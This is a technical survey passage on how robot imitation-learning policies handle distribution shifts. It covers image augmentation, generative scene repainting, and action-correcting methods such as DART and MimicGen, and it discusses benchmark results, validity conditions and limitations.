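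| Visual and behavioural | 5 | The carrot lies somewhere else |
| Semantic and behavioural | 4 | "Put carrot on plate" becomes "put carrot in sink" |
| Visual and semantic | 1 | A new object colour, when the instruction names the colour |
| All three | 1 | A zucchini replaces the carrot |

An appearance shift is visual but not behavioural, and a behaviour shift is any change that passes the behavioural test. The formal tests correctly classify the colour-sorting case as both visual and behavioural, although none of the five axes in that category quite describes it. The taxonomy classifies changes by kind but not by size, so moving a carrot one centimetre falls under the same axis as moving it thirty.

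Gao and colleagues then tested three vision-language-action models on a real robot arm, with 55 changes to four base tasks. Except for new viewpoints, the models generally handled purely visual changes better than behavioural ones. Training one model on a much larger and more varied dataset raised its average success on the visual and behavioural axes from 22% to 48%, but did not significantly improve its handling of new viewpoints. Each model had only five attempts per change, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single result.

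### Which changes cost a policy most

In an older experiment by Xie and colleagues on picking up objects from a cabinet top, all the changes tested on the real robot were appearance shifts. The patterned cabinet top and the turned camera lowered the success rate most, roughly halving it from 91.7%. Success fell only to 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% with new lighting and 80.6% with new distractor objects. The new backgrounds used the same patterned paper as the cabinet top, but on the wall behind it.

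Coverage explains part of this ranking, because the demonstrations varied widely in background but not in the pose of the robot's head. Changes in the correct action can't explain the ranking, since the correct action was the same in every case.

Xie and colleagues also built a simulator, Factor World, to vary one factor at a time. They studied seven factors in three tasks: moving a block to a goal, moving it between bins and opening a door. The simulated policies were small networks trained by behavioural cloning. Lighting, distractors and backgrounds were again easier than table textures and camera positions. For these policies, a behaviour shift was not always worse than an appearance shift, since a new table position, which requires the arm to reach somewhere else, was about as hard as a new table texture.

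Xie and colleagues varied the position of the camera or table within 2.5, 5 or 7.5 cm of its usual place, and the generalisation gap roughly doubled as the range widened. They drew the training and test positions from the same range, so the larger gap reflects sparser coverage more than a need to go beyond the demonstrations.

Variety in the training data had the largest effect. Xie and colleagues used 2,000 demonstrations for the first task and 1,000 for each of the others, spread across 5, 20, 50 or 100 environments, each with its own combination of colours, lighting, positions and other factors. The largest gap for any factor fell from 0.4 with five environments to below 0.1 with 100. The number of demonstrations stayed the same, so the improvement came from variety. Part of the narrowing occurred because some policies did slightly worse in their training environments as the number of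 environments rose, but success in the altered environments also improved.

### Do small shifts add up?

A robot in a new kitchen will probably face new lighting, a new counter and a new camera angle at once. Suppose a policy always succeeds in its original scene, and that either new lighting or a new counter alone would cut its success rate to 0.8. Researchers have compared the combined effect of these two changes against two different baselines.

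Xie and colleagues compare the joint success rate with the rate under the harder shift alone, which is 0.8 here. Anything lower means that the second shift reduced success further. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the product of the two effects, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the expected result if the shifts cause failures independently. A joint success rate of 0.70 would therefore count as compounding under the first comparison and as better than expected under the second.

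In Factor World, changing two factors at once produced a generalization gap within 6% of the gap for the harder factor alone in 16 of the 21 possible pairs. Some pairs, such as new lighting with new distractors, produced a smaller gap than the harder factor did alone. Xie and colleagues concluded that researchers can study the factors one at a time.

LIBERO-Plus adds changes to LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, on six kinds of change and all 15 pairs of them, with 2,000 attempts at each. For every pair, the model's success rate was lower than the product of its success rates under each change alone, and 12 of the 15 differences were statistically significant. The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the pairs.

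| Pair of changes | Harder change alone | Product | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and lighting | 82.1 | 70.4 | 67.1 |
| Object layout and image noise | 71.5 | 51.3 | 44.6 |
| Background and camera | 57.3 | 49.1 | 37.7 |
| Camera and robot's starting pose | 39.1 | 22.4 | 19.1 |

The policies behaved differently, and the different measures do not explain why these findings differ. By Xie and colleagues' measure, performance under the 15 pairs of changes was still 18% to 51% below performance under the harder change alone, and no pair came within 6%.

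Compounding was probably harder to detect in Factor World partly because many of the effects there were small. If two shifts each leave 0.95 of the original success rate, the estimate for the pair is 0.95 based on the harder shift alone and about 0.90 based on the product. The product is only 5% lower, so a pair that followed the product rule exactly would still fall within the 6% band. The single changes in LIBERO-Plus did more damage, which makes compounding easier to detect.

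The real-robot pairs that Xie and colleagues tested can't settle the matter either. The success rate was 52.8% with new table textures alone, 55.6% with new textures and backgrounds, and 50.0% with new textures and distractors. With three table textures and twelve attempts on each, these are 19, 20 and 18 successes out of 36. Each pair therefore differed from the texture alone by one success.

Later results suggest that the effects of different changes compound. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested 12 vision-language-action models under three combinations of changes, chosen to be representative. The average robustness score fell from 16.5 with one category of change to 2.9 with three.

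Success rates for single changes can't predict the success rate under both changes on their own, because they don't show which scenes failed. If new lighting and a new counter each cause failures in a fifth of scenes, the joint rate can stay at 0.8 when those are the same scenes, but drops to 0.6 when they don't overlap at all. Both figures assume that the policy can handle the two changes together in any scene where it can handle each separately.

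*Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) checked that assumption by running six policies on 400 simulated scenes, first with each of six changes alone and then with all six together, at three levels of severity. Failures from different changes tended to occur in the same scenes. But at medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded under each change alone and failed under the combination in 13.5% of scenes, while in another 13.75% it failed under at least one change alone and succeeded under the combination. Because these two groups were nearly equal in size, the overall success rate did not show the mismatches, which made up more than a quarter of the scenes.

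At mild severity, three quarters of another policy's failures under the combination came in scenes where that policy, VLA-JEPA, had passed every separate test. Some of those failures may be due to chance, because VLA-JEPA's actions are partly random. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for the three policies of this kind and found similar rates, but random failures would also recur at similar rates. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of the three, so random choice of actions can't explain its reversals.

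## Image augmentation, which changes the picture and keeps the action

Xie and colleagues closed most of the generalisation gap in their simulator by spreading the demonstrations over 100 environments instead of five. Few people can do that with a real robot. Image augmentation creates some of the missing variety from existing recordings by randomly altering the camera images during training and leaving the demonstrated actions unchanged.

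### The method and when it is valid

Let g stand for a random alteration of an image, such as a shift by a few pixels, drawn from a set of alterations that the engineer chooses. Cloning with augmentation makes this loss as small as possible:

L_aug(θ) = − mean of log π_θ(a | g(o)), over all pairs (o, a) in the demonstrations and random draws of g

Training differs from ordinary behavior cloning only in that the altered image g(o) replaces the original image o. A new g is usually drawn each time an image is used, so a long training run averages over many altered versions of each image.

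The loss is lowest when the policy gives the demonstrated action as much probability as it can on every altered copy. Training therefore pushes the policy towards invariance, which means giving the same output when the input changes in the ways the engineer specifies by choosing g. Random brightness changes teach a policy to tolerate dim rooms. The loss doesn't directly train it to tolerate a tilted camera, although this sometimes happens as a side effect.

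The method also assumes something about the demonstrator, who never saw the altered image:

p(a | g(o)) = p(a | o)

Here p is the demonstrator's probability of choosing action a. The equation holds if the demonstrator would have done the same thing had the scene looked like the altered picture. g may change the irrelevant factors v freely, but it must leave the relevant factors u alone or change them so little that the old action still works.

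Strong colour changes are valid when the task is to push a red block into the corner. Rotating the image's hues turns the block yellow, green or blue, but the correct push stays the same. A policy that steers towards anything red has a high loss on most of the altered copies, so training favours steering towards the block.

The same alteration ruins a sorting task. Suppose the demonstrator pushes red blocks to the left and blue blocks to the right, in equal numbers, on a grey table. After a random rotation around the full colour circle, a block that appears green is equally likely to have been red or blue. The policy can do no better than give each side a probability of 0.5. Its loss on that choice is log 2, or about 0.69, when it could have been 0 without the rotation, and it sends half the blocks the wrong way.

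The strength of the alteration also matters. Red and blue are 120 degrees apart on the colour circle, so if hues are rotated by up to 60 degrees either way, an altered red can't be mistaken for an altered blue. With rotations of up to 90 degrees, a third of the altered pictures could have come from either colour. MAGICAL used 8.6 degrees, which is well within the safe range.

Chen and colleagues found that augmentation cut the cloned policy's score from 940 to 730 out of 1,000 on finger-spin, a simulated task in which a robotic finger spins a hinged object. They believe randomly rotating the image hurt the policy by obscuring the finger's angle, which determines the right action. Shifting the image didn't help, because the objects always stay in the same place.

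### The ordinary alterations

Most augmentation uses cheap operations that need no knowledge of what is in the picture:

- Crops and shifts move the picture within its frame. In their simulator, Xie and colleagues add a border of 4 pixels to an 84 × 84 image and cut out a random 84 × 84 window.
- Colour and lighting changes alter brightness, contrast, saturation or hue.
- Noise, blur and cut-outs corrupt pixels or blank out patches, so that the policy can't depend on any one of them.

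Shifting the whole image during training helps when a block has moved a small distance, even though the shift moves the robot, the block and the target together, as if someone had nudged the camera. Suppose one pixel covers one centimetre and training shifts the image by up to 5 pixels. The block then appears up to 5 cm from its usual place in the training images, always paired with the usual action. When the block really is 2 cm to the left, the picture resembles the training images and the policy gives the usual action, which works if the gripper has 2 cm to spare.

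When a block starts 30 cm from its position in the demonstrations, the picture is unlike anything in training and the usual action is wrong. Larger image shifts would address only the first problem. The robot and block stay the same distance apart in every altered copy, so a policy that steers by that distance has no lower a loss than one that replays the demonstrated path. Training therefore doesn't favor the steering policy, even though only that policy would reach the moved block.

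### Results from ordinary augmentation

The results of Chen and colleagues fit this account. They compared augmentation with representation learning, which teaches the network useful features of images through a side task, such as reconstructing a picture or matching two altered copies of the same picture. The table shows scores for cloning from five demonstrations on MatchRegions, the MAGICAL task of pushing all blocks of one colour into a region. The last column gives the range of scores across five kinds of representation learning, each used before cloning with augmentation.

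| Variant | No augmentation | Augmentation | Representation learning as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68–0.72 |
| Jitter | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Colour | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Shape | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.60–0.64 |
| Layout | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04–0.05 |
| Average of all eight variants | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.41–0.42 |

Augmentation improved the score whenever the blocks stayed near their original positions but had no effect when they moved to random ones. Representation learning did not improve the average score, even though it used 150,000 extra steps of random driving data.

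Its gain on Colour is an exception, and MoveToRegion shows a larger exception. On that task, augmentation lowered the Colour score from 0.84 to 0.54, although the alteration was valid because colour is irrelevant there. Representation learning raised the score to at least 0.97. The policies trained with it also did better when colour and position changed together (0.42 to 0.50, against 0.28), so they weren't just replaying a route. A valid alteration can evidently still do harm, and nobody has established why.

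Augmentation usually had the largest effect of anything Chen and colleagues tried across ten tasks from three benchmarks, and no kind of representation learning helped consistently. On new levels of the video game Fruitbot, augmentation raised the average score from 2.2 to 13.7. The researchers suggest that representation learning tends to capture the most conspicuous features of a picture, which is useful for telling birds from cars. But the choice between turning left and right can depend on a few degrees of heading that a person would hardly notice.

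Xie and colleagues separated the effects of crops and colour changes on their real robot. They trained four versions of the policy: one without augmentation, one with random crops, one with photometric distortion, and one with both. The photometric distortion varied brightness, contrast and saturation, added noise, and blanked out patches.

Random crops helped most with new camera positions and new table textures. A crop resembles a small camera movement, so the improvement with camera positions was expected. The improvement with textures surprised Xie and colleagues, because shifting an image doesn't change the pattern on the table. Perhaps random crops stop the network from tying an action to a particular patch of tabletop at a particular place in the image, but the researchers did not test an explanation. Photometric distortion also helped with table textures, as expected.

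The success rates given earlier for this robot are for the version trained with both kinds of augmentation. Even where augmentation helped most, the policy failed about half the time. In simulation, Xie and colleagues also tried R3M and CLIP, two image networks pretrained on large datasets from outside robotics. Policies built on them did well in the training environments but much worse in new ones.

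### A game agent that receives numbers

The same method works on inputs other than images. In *Improving Generalization in Game Agents with Data Augmentation in Imitation Learning*, Yadgaroff, Sestini and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate a player in a three-dimensional city game. The agent has to reach a building, press a button and get through the door before it closes. It receives a list of numbers, including the direction and distance to the goal and a small map of the objects around it. The researchers altered these numbers and kept the action, stating that they assumed a small change would leave it correct.

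One study trained models on 78 demonstrations, trying 38 combinations of six image alterations at several dataset sizes. It then tested the 19 models that did best in the original city on four altered versions of it.

| Test | Distance the building moved (game units) | Building turned by | Obstacles | Augmented models that beat the plain one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 17° | 6 | 16 of 19 |
| 2 | 3 | 0° | 17 | 5 of 19 |
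| 3 | 27 | 21° | 5 | 17 of 19 |
| 4 | 79 | 150° | 5 | 1 of 19 |

In the fourth test, the goal is behind the agent, which has to take a route that no demonstration shows. Augmentation almost never helped in this test. It rarely helped with 17 obstacles either, even though the building had hardly moved. This was probably because the agent had to steer around things that had not been in its way before. The counts are rough because results varied widely between training runs and the 19 models share many alterations.

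One alteration clearly hurt performance. Models trained with random cells of the agent's map blanked out averaged half the success rate of the plain model. This alteration probably breaks the validity condition, because when it removes an obstacle from the map, the training example still shows the agent swerving to avoid it.

"Scaling", which multiplies the numbers by a random factor, performed best on average. The paper gives the factor as between 0.0003 and 0.0006, which would shrink every distance almost to zero. That may be a misprint for a factor very close to 1, so anyone copying the method should check the value first.

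### Repainting the scene with image generators

Image generators can make changes that cropping and colour adjustments cannot, such as putting a patterned cloth on the table or a second mug beside the first. From late 2022, several groups applied them to robot recordings. *CACTI* (2022) and *RoboAgent* (2023) edited recordings frame by frame. Chen, Kiami and colleagues (2023) argue in *GenAug* that in tabletop pick-and-place, the original action still applies after an edit as long as the object and its target stay in roughly the same positions.

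Their system enforces that condition. A person marks which pixels belong to the object and the target. The generator can then repaint either one within its outline, replace it with a different object in the same spot, or repaint everything around them. It can also add distractors, but the system discards any that overlap the object or the target. Ten demonstrations of a task, edited 100 times each, yield 1,000 examples.

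Chen, Kiami and colleagues tested the trained network on photographs of new scenes to see whether it chose the right points for picking up and putting down. It was right in 80% of unfamiliar surroundings, compared with 38% when trained without the generated images. With unfamiliar objects to pick up, the generated images raised its accuracy from 10% to 46%.

In *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) extended the idea with ROSIE, a system that automatically finds the region to edit and rewrites the instruction to match the new picture. They took 779 recordings of a robot putting cans into a drawer and repainted the drawer as a metal sink. The retrained robot put cans into a real sink, which it had never done before, in 6 of 10 attempts, while the original policy failed every time. The old actions could work for the new task because lowering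 a can into a sink takes much the same motion as lowering it into a drawer.

ROSIE also raised success on new tablecloths and beside sinks from 33% to 71%. It helped much less when the robot had to pick up a coke can with other coke cans on the table, although this also looks like a problem of appearance. Success there went from 33% to 37%, a difference of one attempt in 27.

Later tools have made such editing easier. *RoboEngine* (2025) separates the robot from its background and generates new backgrounds with a few lines of code, and *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery* (2025) edits distractors into real images. When each frame is edited separately, the new tablecloth can change slightly from one frame to the next or differ between the robot's two camera views.

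*ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) redraws the whole video instead of editing frames separately. It extracts the outlines from every frame, and a video generator fills them in to match a new description, such as a red bowl instead of a black one. A robot arm trained on 100 demonstrations with only black objects failed all 40 attempts with coloured ones. After also training on seven recoloured versions of each demonstration, it succeeded in 19 of 40. It succeeded in 23 of 40 with black objects, so the recoloured videos had removed most of the loss due to colour.

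Another of their experiments resembles the sorting task that strong colour changes ruined. They recorded a robot picking up a red cube, recoloured the cube blue, and changed the instruction to ask for the blue cube. Colour matters here too, but the altered example stays correct because the instruction changes with the picture. When the robot was shown both cubes and told to take the blue one, it succeeded in 9 of 21 attempts, up from none before the augmentation. A robot that chose at random and grasped as reliably as it did with a single cube would have succeeded about five times, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

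### Whether stronger alterations would go further

MAGICAL used weak alterations, so its poor results are weak evidence of how well augmentation at its best can handle appearance shifts. In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, a successor to the π0 model, on 1,793 demonstrations of placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. They then replaced half of the recordings with repainted versions. They also compared other mixtures in longer training runs. The table shows success rates in per cent, each from 150 attempts.

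| Training data | Training steps | Original scene | New distractors | Steel tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 30,000 | 66.7 | 18.0 | 50.7 |
| Half recorded, half repainted | 30,000 | 76.7 | 45.3 | 67.3 |
| One third recorded, two thirds repainted | 30,000 | 68.0 | 50.7 | 58.7 |
| One third recorded, two thirds repainted | 45,000 | 71.3 | 66.0 | 60.7 |
| Half recorded, half with RoboEngine backgrounds | 45,000 | 57.3 | 53.3 | 41.3 |
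| Half recorded, half with noise around the objects | 45,000 | 68.7 | 52.0 | 48.0 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because the amount of data and training is the same. Repainting more than doubled success among new distractors, even though the model already had broad pretraining. A larger repainted share helped with distractors but hurt in the other two conditions. Tandon and colleagues trained each version only once per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

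In the last row, the altered copies had static, blur, coarse pixels, random colours or plain black everywhere except on the robot and the task objects. These crude changes worked about as well among distractors as backgrounds from an image generator, which is the most surprising result in the table. Chen, Kiami and colleagues had found something similar in simulation. After 100 demonstrations, one of their networks succeeded in 9.8% of unfamiliar surroundings without augmentation, 79.1% with random photographs pasted in as backgrounds, and 77.6% with generated scenes. Generated scenes with matching depth images reached 91.2%.

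In regions the policy should ignore, variation seems to matter more than realism. This doesn't hold for the task objects. With an unfamiliar target object, the same network scored 52.6% without augmentation, 35.5% with random backgrounds and 83.6% with generated scenes.

Gains over a policy that already uses ordinary augmentation can be modest. Kim and colleagues added redrawn videos to the training of OpenVLA-OFT, which already includes image augmentation. Success on a sample of LIBERO-Plus rose from 82.3% to 85.5%. The largest gain, 22.5 percentage points, was on new camera viewpoints, even though the editing did not deliberately change the viewpoint. Success under changed lighting did not improve, and performance on reworded instructions got worse, probably because the training instructions had become less like the benchmark's. Training on redrawn videos alone reduced overall success to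 64.3%.

*EgoMirror* (2026) reports a similar kind of gain in cloth folding, from 35% to 50% across five tabletop textures, after changing the textures in the training videos but keeping the motions the same.

These results are strong evidence that better repainting helps when only the appearance changes. None of them shows a policy reaching for an object in a part of the workspace that the demonstrations left out, and repainting alone cannot supply the missing examples. If all ten demonstrations start with the block at the bottom right, a million repainted copies still only show how to push a block from there. If the generator moves the block to the bottom left but keeps the action, it trains the robot to go to the bottom right when the block is at the bottom left.

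Yu and colleagues list the lack of new motions as a limitation of ROSIE, and Chen, Kiami and colleagues say the same of GenAug. *One Demo is Worth a Thousand Trajectories* (2026) argues that a policy needs new actions as well as new views to handle objects in new places.

This is a limit on the data, and a policy can sometimes do better than its data. The egocentric policies in MAGICAL did so on MoveToRegion, though mostly because of the camera view.

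An image generator can't determine which alterations are valid. An engineer who turns on recolouring has decided that the block's colour doesn't matter. That decision is easy for a wall or a tablecloth, but harder for things more closely involved in the task. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026), which deals with farm robots, relies on domain knowledge to alter the parts of the image that matter to the job.

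## Augmentation that also changes the action

A training image in which the block has been moved becomes a useful example if someone also works out what the robot should do now. This second kind of augmentation alters the situation, recomputes the action, and makes this loss as small as possible:

L_re(θ) = − mean of log π_θ(h_g(a) | g(o)), over all pairs (o, a) in the demonstrations and random draws of g

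Here g alters the situation and h_g makes the matching change to the action. Finding h_g is the hard part. Image augmentation is the special case in which h_g(a) = a. If g moves an object and h_g moves the reach with it, training pushes the policy towards equivariance, which means that its output changes to match changes in its input. If g instead puts the robot off course, h_g(a) is a correction, and the policy learns to recover from its own errors.

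### Shifted roads and corrected steering

An early solution comes from ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It learned in about five minutes by watching a person drive. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings never show how to get back there, and the network's errors can compound until the van leaves the road. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes software that shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. It paired each new image with the steering direction that would bring the van to the point the driver had been heading for, a fixed distance ahead.

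Suppose the driver is heading straight down the middle of a straight road towards a point 10 metres ahead, and the software creates a copy of the camera image as it would look from 1 metre further right. Everything on the road must move left in the copy. On flat ground, the movement is inversely proportional to distance, so a patch of road 5 metres away moves four times as far as one 20 metres away. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau therefore shifts pixels near the bottom of the image, where the road is closest, more than those near the top.

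The driver's target is now 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left. A van with its wheel held at a fixed angle follows a circle. If the target is d metres ahead and s metres to the side, the circle through it has radius

r = (d² + s²) / 2s = (100 + 1) / 2 = 50.5 metres

The steering label therefore changes from "straight ahead" to a left turn with a radius of 50.5 metres. A van that followed the whole arc would end up facing about 11 degrees to the left of the road, but in practice the van would not follow it all the way, because the network chose a new direction for every image, up to 25 times a second.

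Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) used the same idea on public roads in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They put three cameras behind the windscreen, so the two outer ones recorded real off-centre views. Software warped the image from the nearest camera to simulate other displacements and all rotations. It treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away, which distorts cars, poles and trees.

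The corrected label steered the car back to its proper position and orientation within two seconds. Because this time is fixed, the correction is gentler at higher speeds. By the arc rule above, a car 1 metre off course would turn on a radius of about 50 metres at 5 metres per second and about 800 metres at 20 metres per second.

After training on less than a hundred hours of driving, the network steered the car about 98% of the time on a typical trip in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. Bojarski and colleagues give no result for a network trained without the off-centre views, so it's unclear how much those views contributed.

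Shifting images and correcting the steering to match doesn't stop a network from learning shortcuts. ALVINN once trained on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in the training direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had learned to steer by the ditch. Shifting the images couldn't have prevented this, since the ditch was on the right in all of them.

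### Knocking the demonstrator off course

Off-course examples can also come from real demonstrations. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the demonstrator's commands during the demonstration. If the demonstrator chooses action a*, the robot carries out a* + ε, where ε is drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²), but the training label is still a*. The noise repeatedly pushes the robot off course, so the data include the demonstrator's corrections.

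DART adjusts σ so that the noise resembles the trained policy's errors, because too little noise produces no useful recoveries and too much ruins the demonstration. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) describes this formally as minimising an upper bound on the mismatch between the noisy demonstrations and the learned policy's runs. For normally distributed noise, this means setting σ² to the policy's mean squared error. If the policy's speed commands are typically wrong by 2 centimetres per second, the noise should be about that large.

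On a real robot grasping objects in clutter, DART performed 62% better than plain cloning on average. In a simulated humanoid task, DART's noise lowered the demonstrator's score by only 5%. DAgger, which lets the partly trained policy act, ran policies that scored 80% below the demonstrator, which would be risky on an expensive robot.

DART doesn't require a hand-written rule for h_g, because the demonstrator supplies every correction. But its disturbances are only as large as the policy's own errors, so the robot won't learn from them what to do when the block starts on the other side of the table.

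### MimicGen moves the motion with the object

*MimicGen* (Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) generates demonstrations for changes of that size. It assumes that a task consists of a known sequence of subtasks, each involving motion relative to one object. To make coffee, for example, the robot grasps a mug, places it on the machine, grasps a coffee pod, then inserts the pod and closes the lid. The first motion is relative to the mug, the third to the pod, and the other two to the machine.

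MimicGen turns a few human demonstrations into many in six steps:

1. Cut each demonstration into segments, one per subtask. Simple checks, such as whether the fingers are touching the mug, detect where a segment ends.
2. Set up a new scene with the objects in different places.
3. Read the pose (position and orientation) of the object that the next subtask involves, choose a recorded segment for that subtask, and move it rigidly with the object.
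4. Join it on with a straight-line movement from the gripper's current pose to the start of the moved segment.
5. Carry out the motion, usually in a simulator, with a little noise added to the commands. Repeat steps 3 to 5 in the same scene for each remaining subtask.
6. Check whether the task succeeded. Keep the run if it did and discard it otherwise.

Step 3 applies this transform to every gripper pose in the segment:

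T_gripper,new = T_object,new · (T_object,old)⁻¹ · T_gripper,old

Each T is a matrix that encodes a position and an orientation. The product of the last two factors is the gripper's pose relative to the object. The first factor places that relative pose at the object's new location.

On a flat table, the position part reduces to p′ = o′ + R(p − o), where o and o′ are the object's old and new positions, p and p′ are the gripper's, and R is the object's rotation. Suppose a mug stood at (40, 20), in centimetres, with its handle pointing left, and the gripper was at (30, 20), facing right towards the handle. In the new scene, the mug is at (10, 50) and has turned 90 degrees anticlockwise, so the handle points towards the front edge of the table.

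- The gripper's old position relative to the mug was (30, 20) − (40, 20) = (−10, 0).
- Turning this by 90 degrees gives (0, −10).
- Adding the mug's new position gives (10, 40).

The gripper also turns by 90 degrees, so it faces the handle again. Adding only the mug's displacement would put the gripper at (0, 50), to the left of the mug, where the handle no longer is.

The simulator renders new camera images during the replay, so the images match the actions. The policy trained on these runs can work from camera images and the robot's joint and gripper readings, without the object poses that MimicGen used to create the data.

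### What the generated demonstrations achieved

For most tasks, Mandlekar and colleagues recorded ten demonstrations and generated 1,000 for each range of starting positions. The table shows success rates in per cent for five of the simulated tasks.

| Task | Ten human demonstrations, original range | Generated, original range | Generated, wider range | Generated, hardest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
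| Put a square nut on a peg | 11.3 | 90.7 | 73.3 | 49.3 |
| Thread a needle through a hole | 19.3 | 98.0 | 60.7 | 38.0 |
| Put a coffee pod in the machine | 74.0 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 77.3 |
| Assemble three pieces | 1.3 | 82.0 | 62.7 | 13.3 |
| Assemble gears | 14.7 | 98.7 | 74.0 | 56.7 |

Each rate is the best that a policy reached at any point in training, which inflates the results somewhat, but far too little to explain the gains.

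The wider range is the most important column. In the ten human demonstrations of the nut task, the peg never moved and the nut started within a strip 11.5 cm long. In the wider range, the peg can be anywhere in a 40 × 40 cm square. That is an extreme shift from the human demonstrations, and repainting images can't address it. The trained policy faces a less extreme shift because the generated runs cover the same range as the test. MimicGen fills in the missing cases before training, so the results don't show that a policy can extend a motion to places its training data left out.

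Noise accounts for part of the improvement. MimicGen computes each command from the gripper's actual position, so later commands correct any error the noise introduces, much as in DART. Without noise, success in the original range fell from 90.7% to 72.0% on the nut task and from 98.0% to 59.3% on the needle task. But when Mandlekar and colleagues simply replayed the ten demonstrations with noise in their original scenes until they had 1,000 successes, the resulting policies reached only 42.0% on the nut task and 74.0% on the needle task.

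In most of the tasks compared, policies trained on 200 generated demonstrations did about as well as policies trained on 200 human ones. Increasing the number of generated demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 helped a lot, but increasing it from 1,000 to 5,000 made little difference.

In the wider gear task, the success check discarded all but 8.2% of attempts, yet the policy trained on the remaining ones reached 74.0% success. Discarding failures skews the data, however. Three of the ten human demonstrations produced more than 850 of the 1,000 successful gear runs. In the wider three-piece task, the generated runs covered only 43.5% of a coarse grid of possible starting arrangements.

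Results on a real robot were much weaker. Policies trained on generated data stacked one block on another in 36% of attempts and completed the coffee task in 14%. Policies trained on the ten human demonstrations never succeeded, even within the narrow range of positions those demonstrations covered. Mandlekar and colleagues suspect the cause was the joining movements, which they had made ten times longer on the real robot for safety. A similar change in simulation cut stacking success from 99.3% to 68.7%. A more flexible type of policy raised real-world stacking to 76% with the same data, so part of the problem lay in the learning method.

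### New tasks and larger displacements

MimicGen needs human demonstrations of every task. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement for some tasks with MESA-Gen, an extended version of MimicGen built to supply data for a set of simulated robot tests. MESA-Gen stores segments of demonstrations in a library sorted by type of action, such as grasping, opening or placing on something, and then by properties of the object. To generate "put the apple on the plate", it can take the grasp from "put the apple in the drawer" and the placement from "put the banana on the plate". If the library has no exact match, it widens the search to related segments.

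MESA-Gen used 1,125 human demonstrations of 80 single-arm tasks to produce 100 demonstrations for each of 806 tasks, at least 726 of which had no human demonstration. Wilcox and colleagues kept only tasks in which more than 10% of attempts succeeded.

MESA-Gen also fixes a weakness in MimicGen's joining step. Suppose the object at (10, 50) is a can, the moved segment starts at (10, 40), and the gripper is on the far side, at (10, 90). MimicGen's straight joining movement would be 50 cm long and, at table height, would pass through the can. MESA-Gen rotates the segment about a vertical axis through the object to bring its start as close to the gripper as possible. Here, half a turn moves the start to (10, 60), 30 cm from the gripper. MESA-Gen also searches the first half of the segment for the best place to join and drops everything before that point.

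Rotating the approach is harmless for a can but could spoil the grasp on an asymmetrical object. MESA-Gen uses a language model to label which objects are symmetrical. For asymmetrical objects, the gripper gradually turns back to the orientation that MimicGen would have given it. Wilcox and colleagues report that their changes increased the success rate.

Recombining segments cannot produce kinds of motion that aren't in the library. The method also moves one arm's path relative to one object, so it couldn't generate demonstrations of one arm handing something to the other. People had to record 2,152 of the 6,833 two-arm demonstrations by remote control.

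### How much of the intent did someone write in?

The block-pushing demonstrations fit two goals, "the top left corner" and "the opposite side". Before MimicGen can generate a run that starts at the bottom left, an engineer has to write a success check. The two goals need different checks, so the engineer, rather than MimicGen, resolves the ambiguity by choosing which one to write.

Naming the reference object resolves a similar ambiguity. If a cup and saucer never move during the demonstrations, the recordings fit "put the cup on the saucer" and "put the cup 30 cm from the table's edge" equally well. Listing the saucer as the reference object rules out the second reading. In MESA-Gen, the description of "open the box and put the apple in it and close it" gives the goal (the apple is in the box and the box is closed) and lists the four steps in order.

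Even the driving systems depended on someone choosing the goal in advance. Steering back to the driver's line is right only if the driver meant to follow it. Bojarski and colleagues discarded recordings of lane changes and turns, which made staying in the lane the goal before training began. DART is the exception, because the demonstrator knows the goal and makes every correction.

MimicGen is a strong answer to the shortage of data, and it divides the work sensibly. A person can write a goal and a list of steps in minutes, and these can cover thousands of runs. The demonstrations supply what is hard to write down, such as how to fit a gear onto a shaft with 1 mm to spare. Once trained, the policy needs neither object poses nor a success check. But the results are poor evidence that a policy can work out the demonstrator's intent from demonstrations, because the parts of that intent that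 matter most for the new scenes came from the written goal and steps.

Generated demonstrations can also lose behavior that the engineer didn't specify. A human demonstrator avoids knocking over a glass without being told to. MimicGen checks only whether the task succeeded at the end, and it joins segments with straight movements that aren't planned around obstacles. Mandlekar and colleagues warn that the data it keeps may include collisions, which the policy will learn to copy.

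## Multitask training

MimicGen needs a simulator, a success check and a list of subtasks for each task. Recordings of other tasks are another source of variety, and they may already exist. A robot that has only pushed one block across one table might learn something useful from recordings of a robot opening drawers in another room. Multitask training uses both sets of recordings to train a single network.

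### The set-up and the loss

Multitask training makes a weighted sum of the tasks' losses as small as possible:

L_multi(θ) = Σ_i w_i L_i(θ)

Here L_i is the cloning loss on task i's demonstrations, and w_i is that task's weight. Engineers often set the weights indirectly by choosing how much of each training batch comes from each task.

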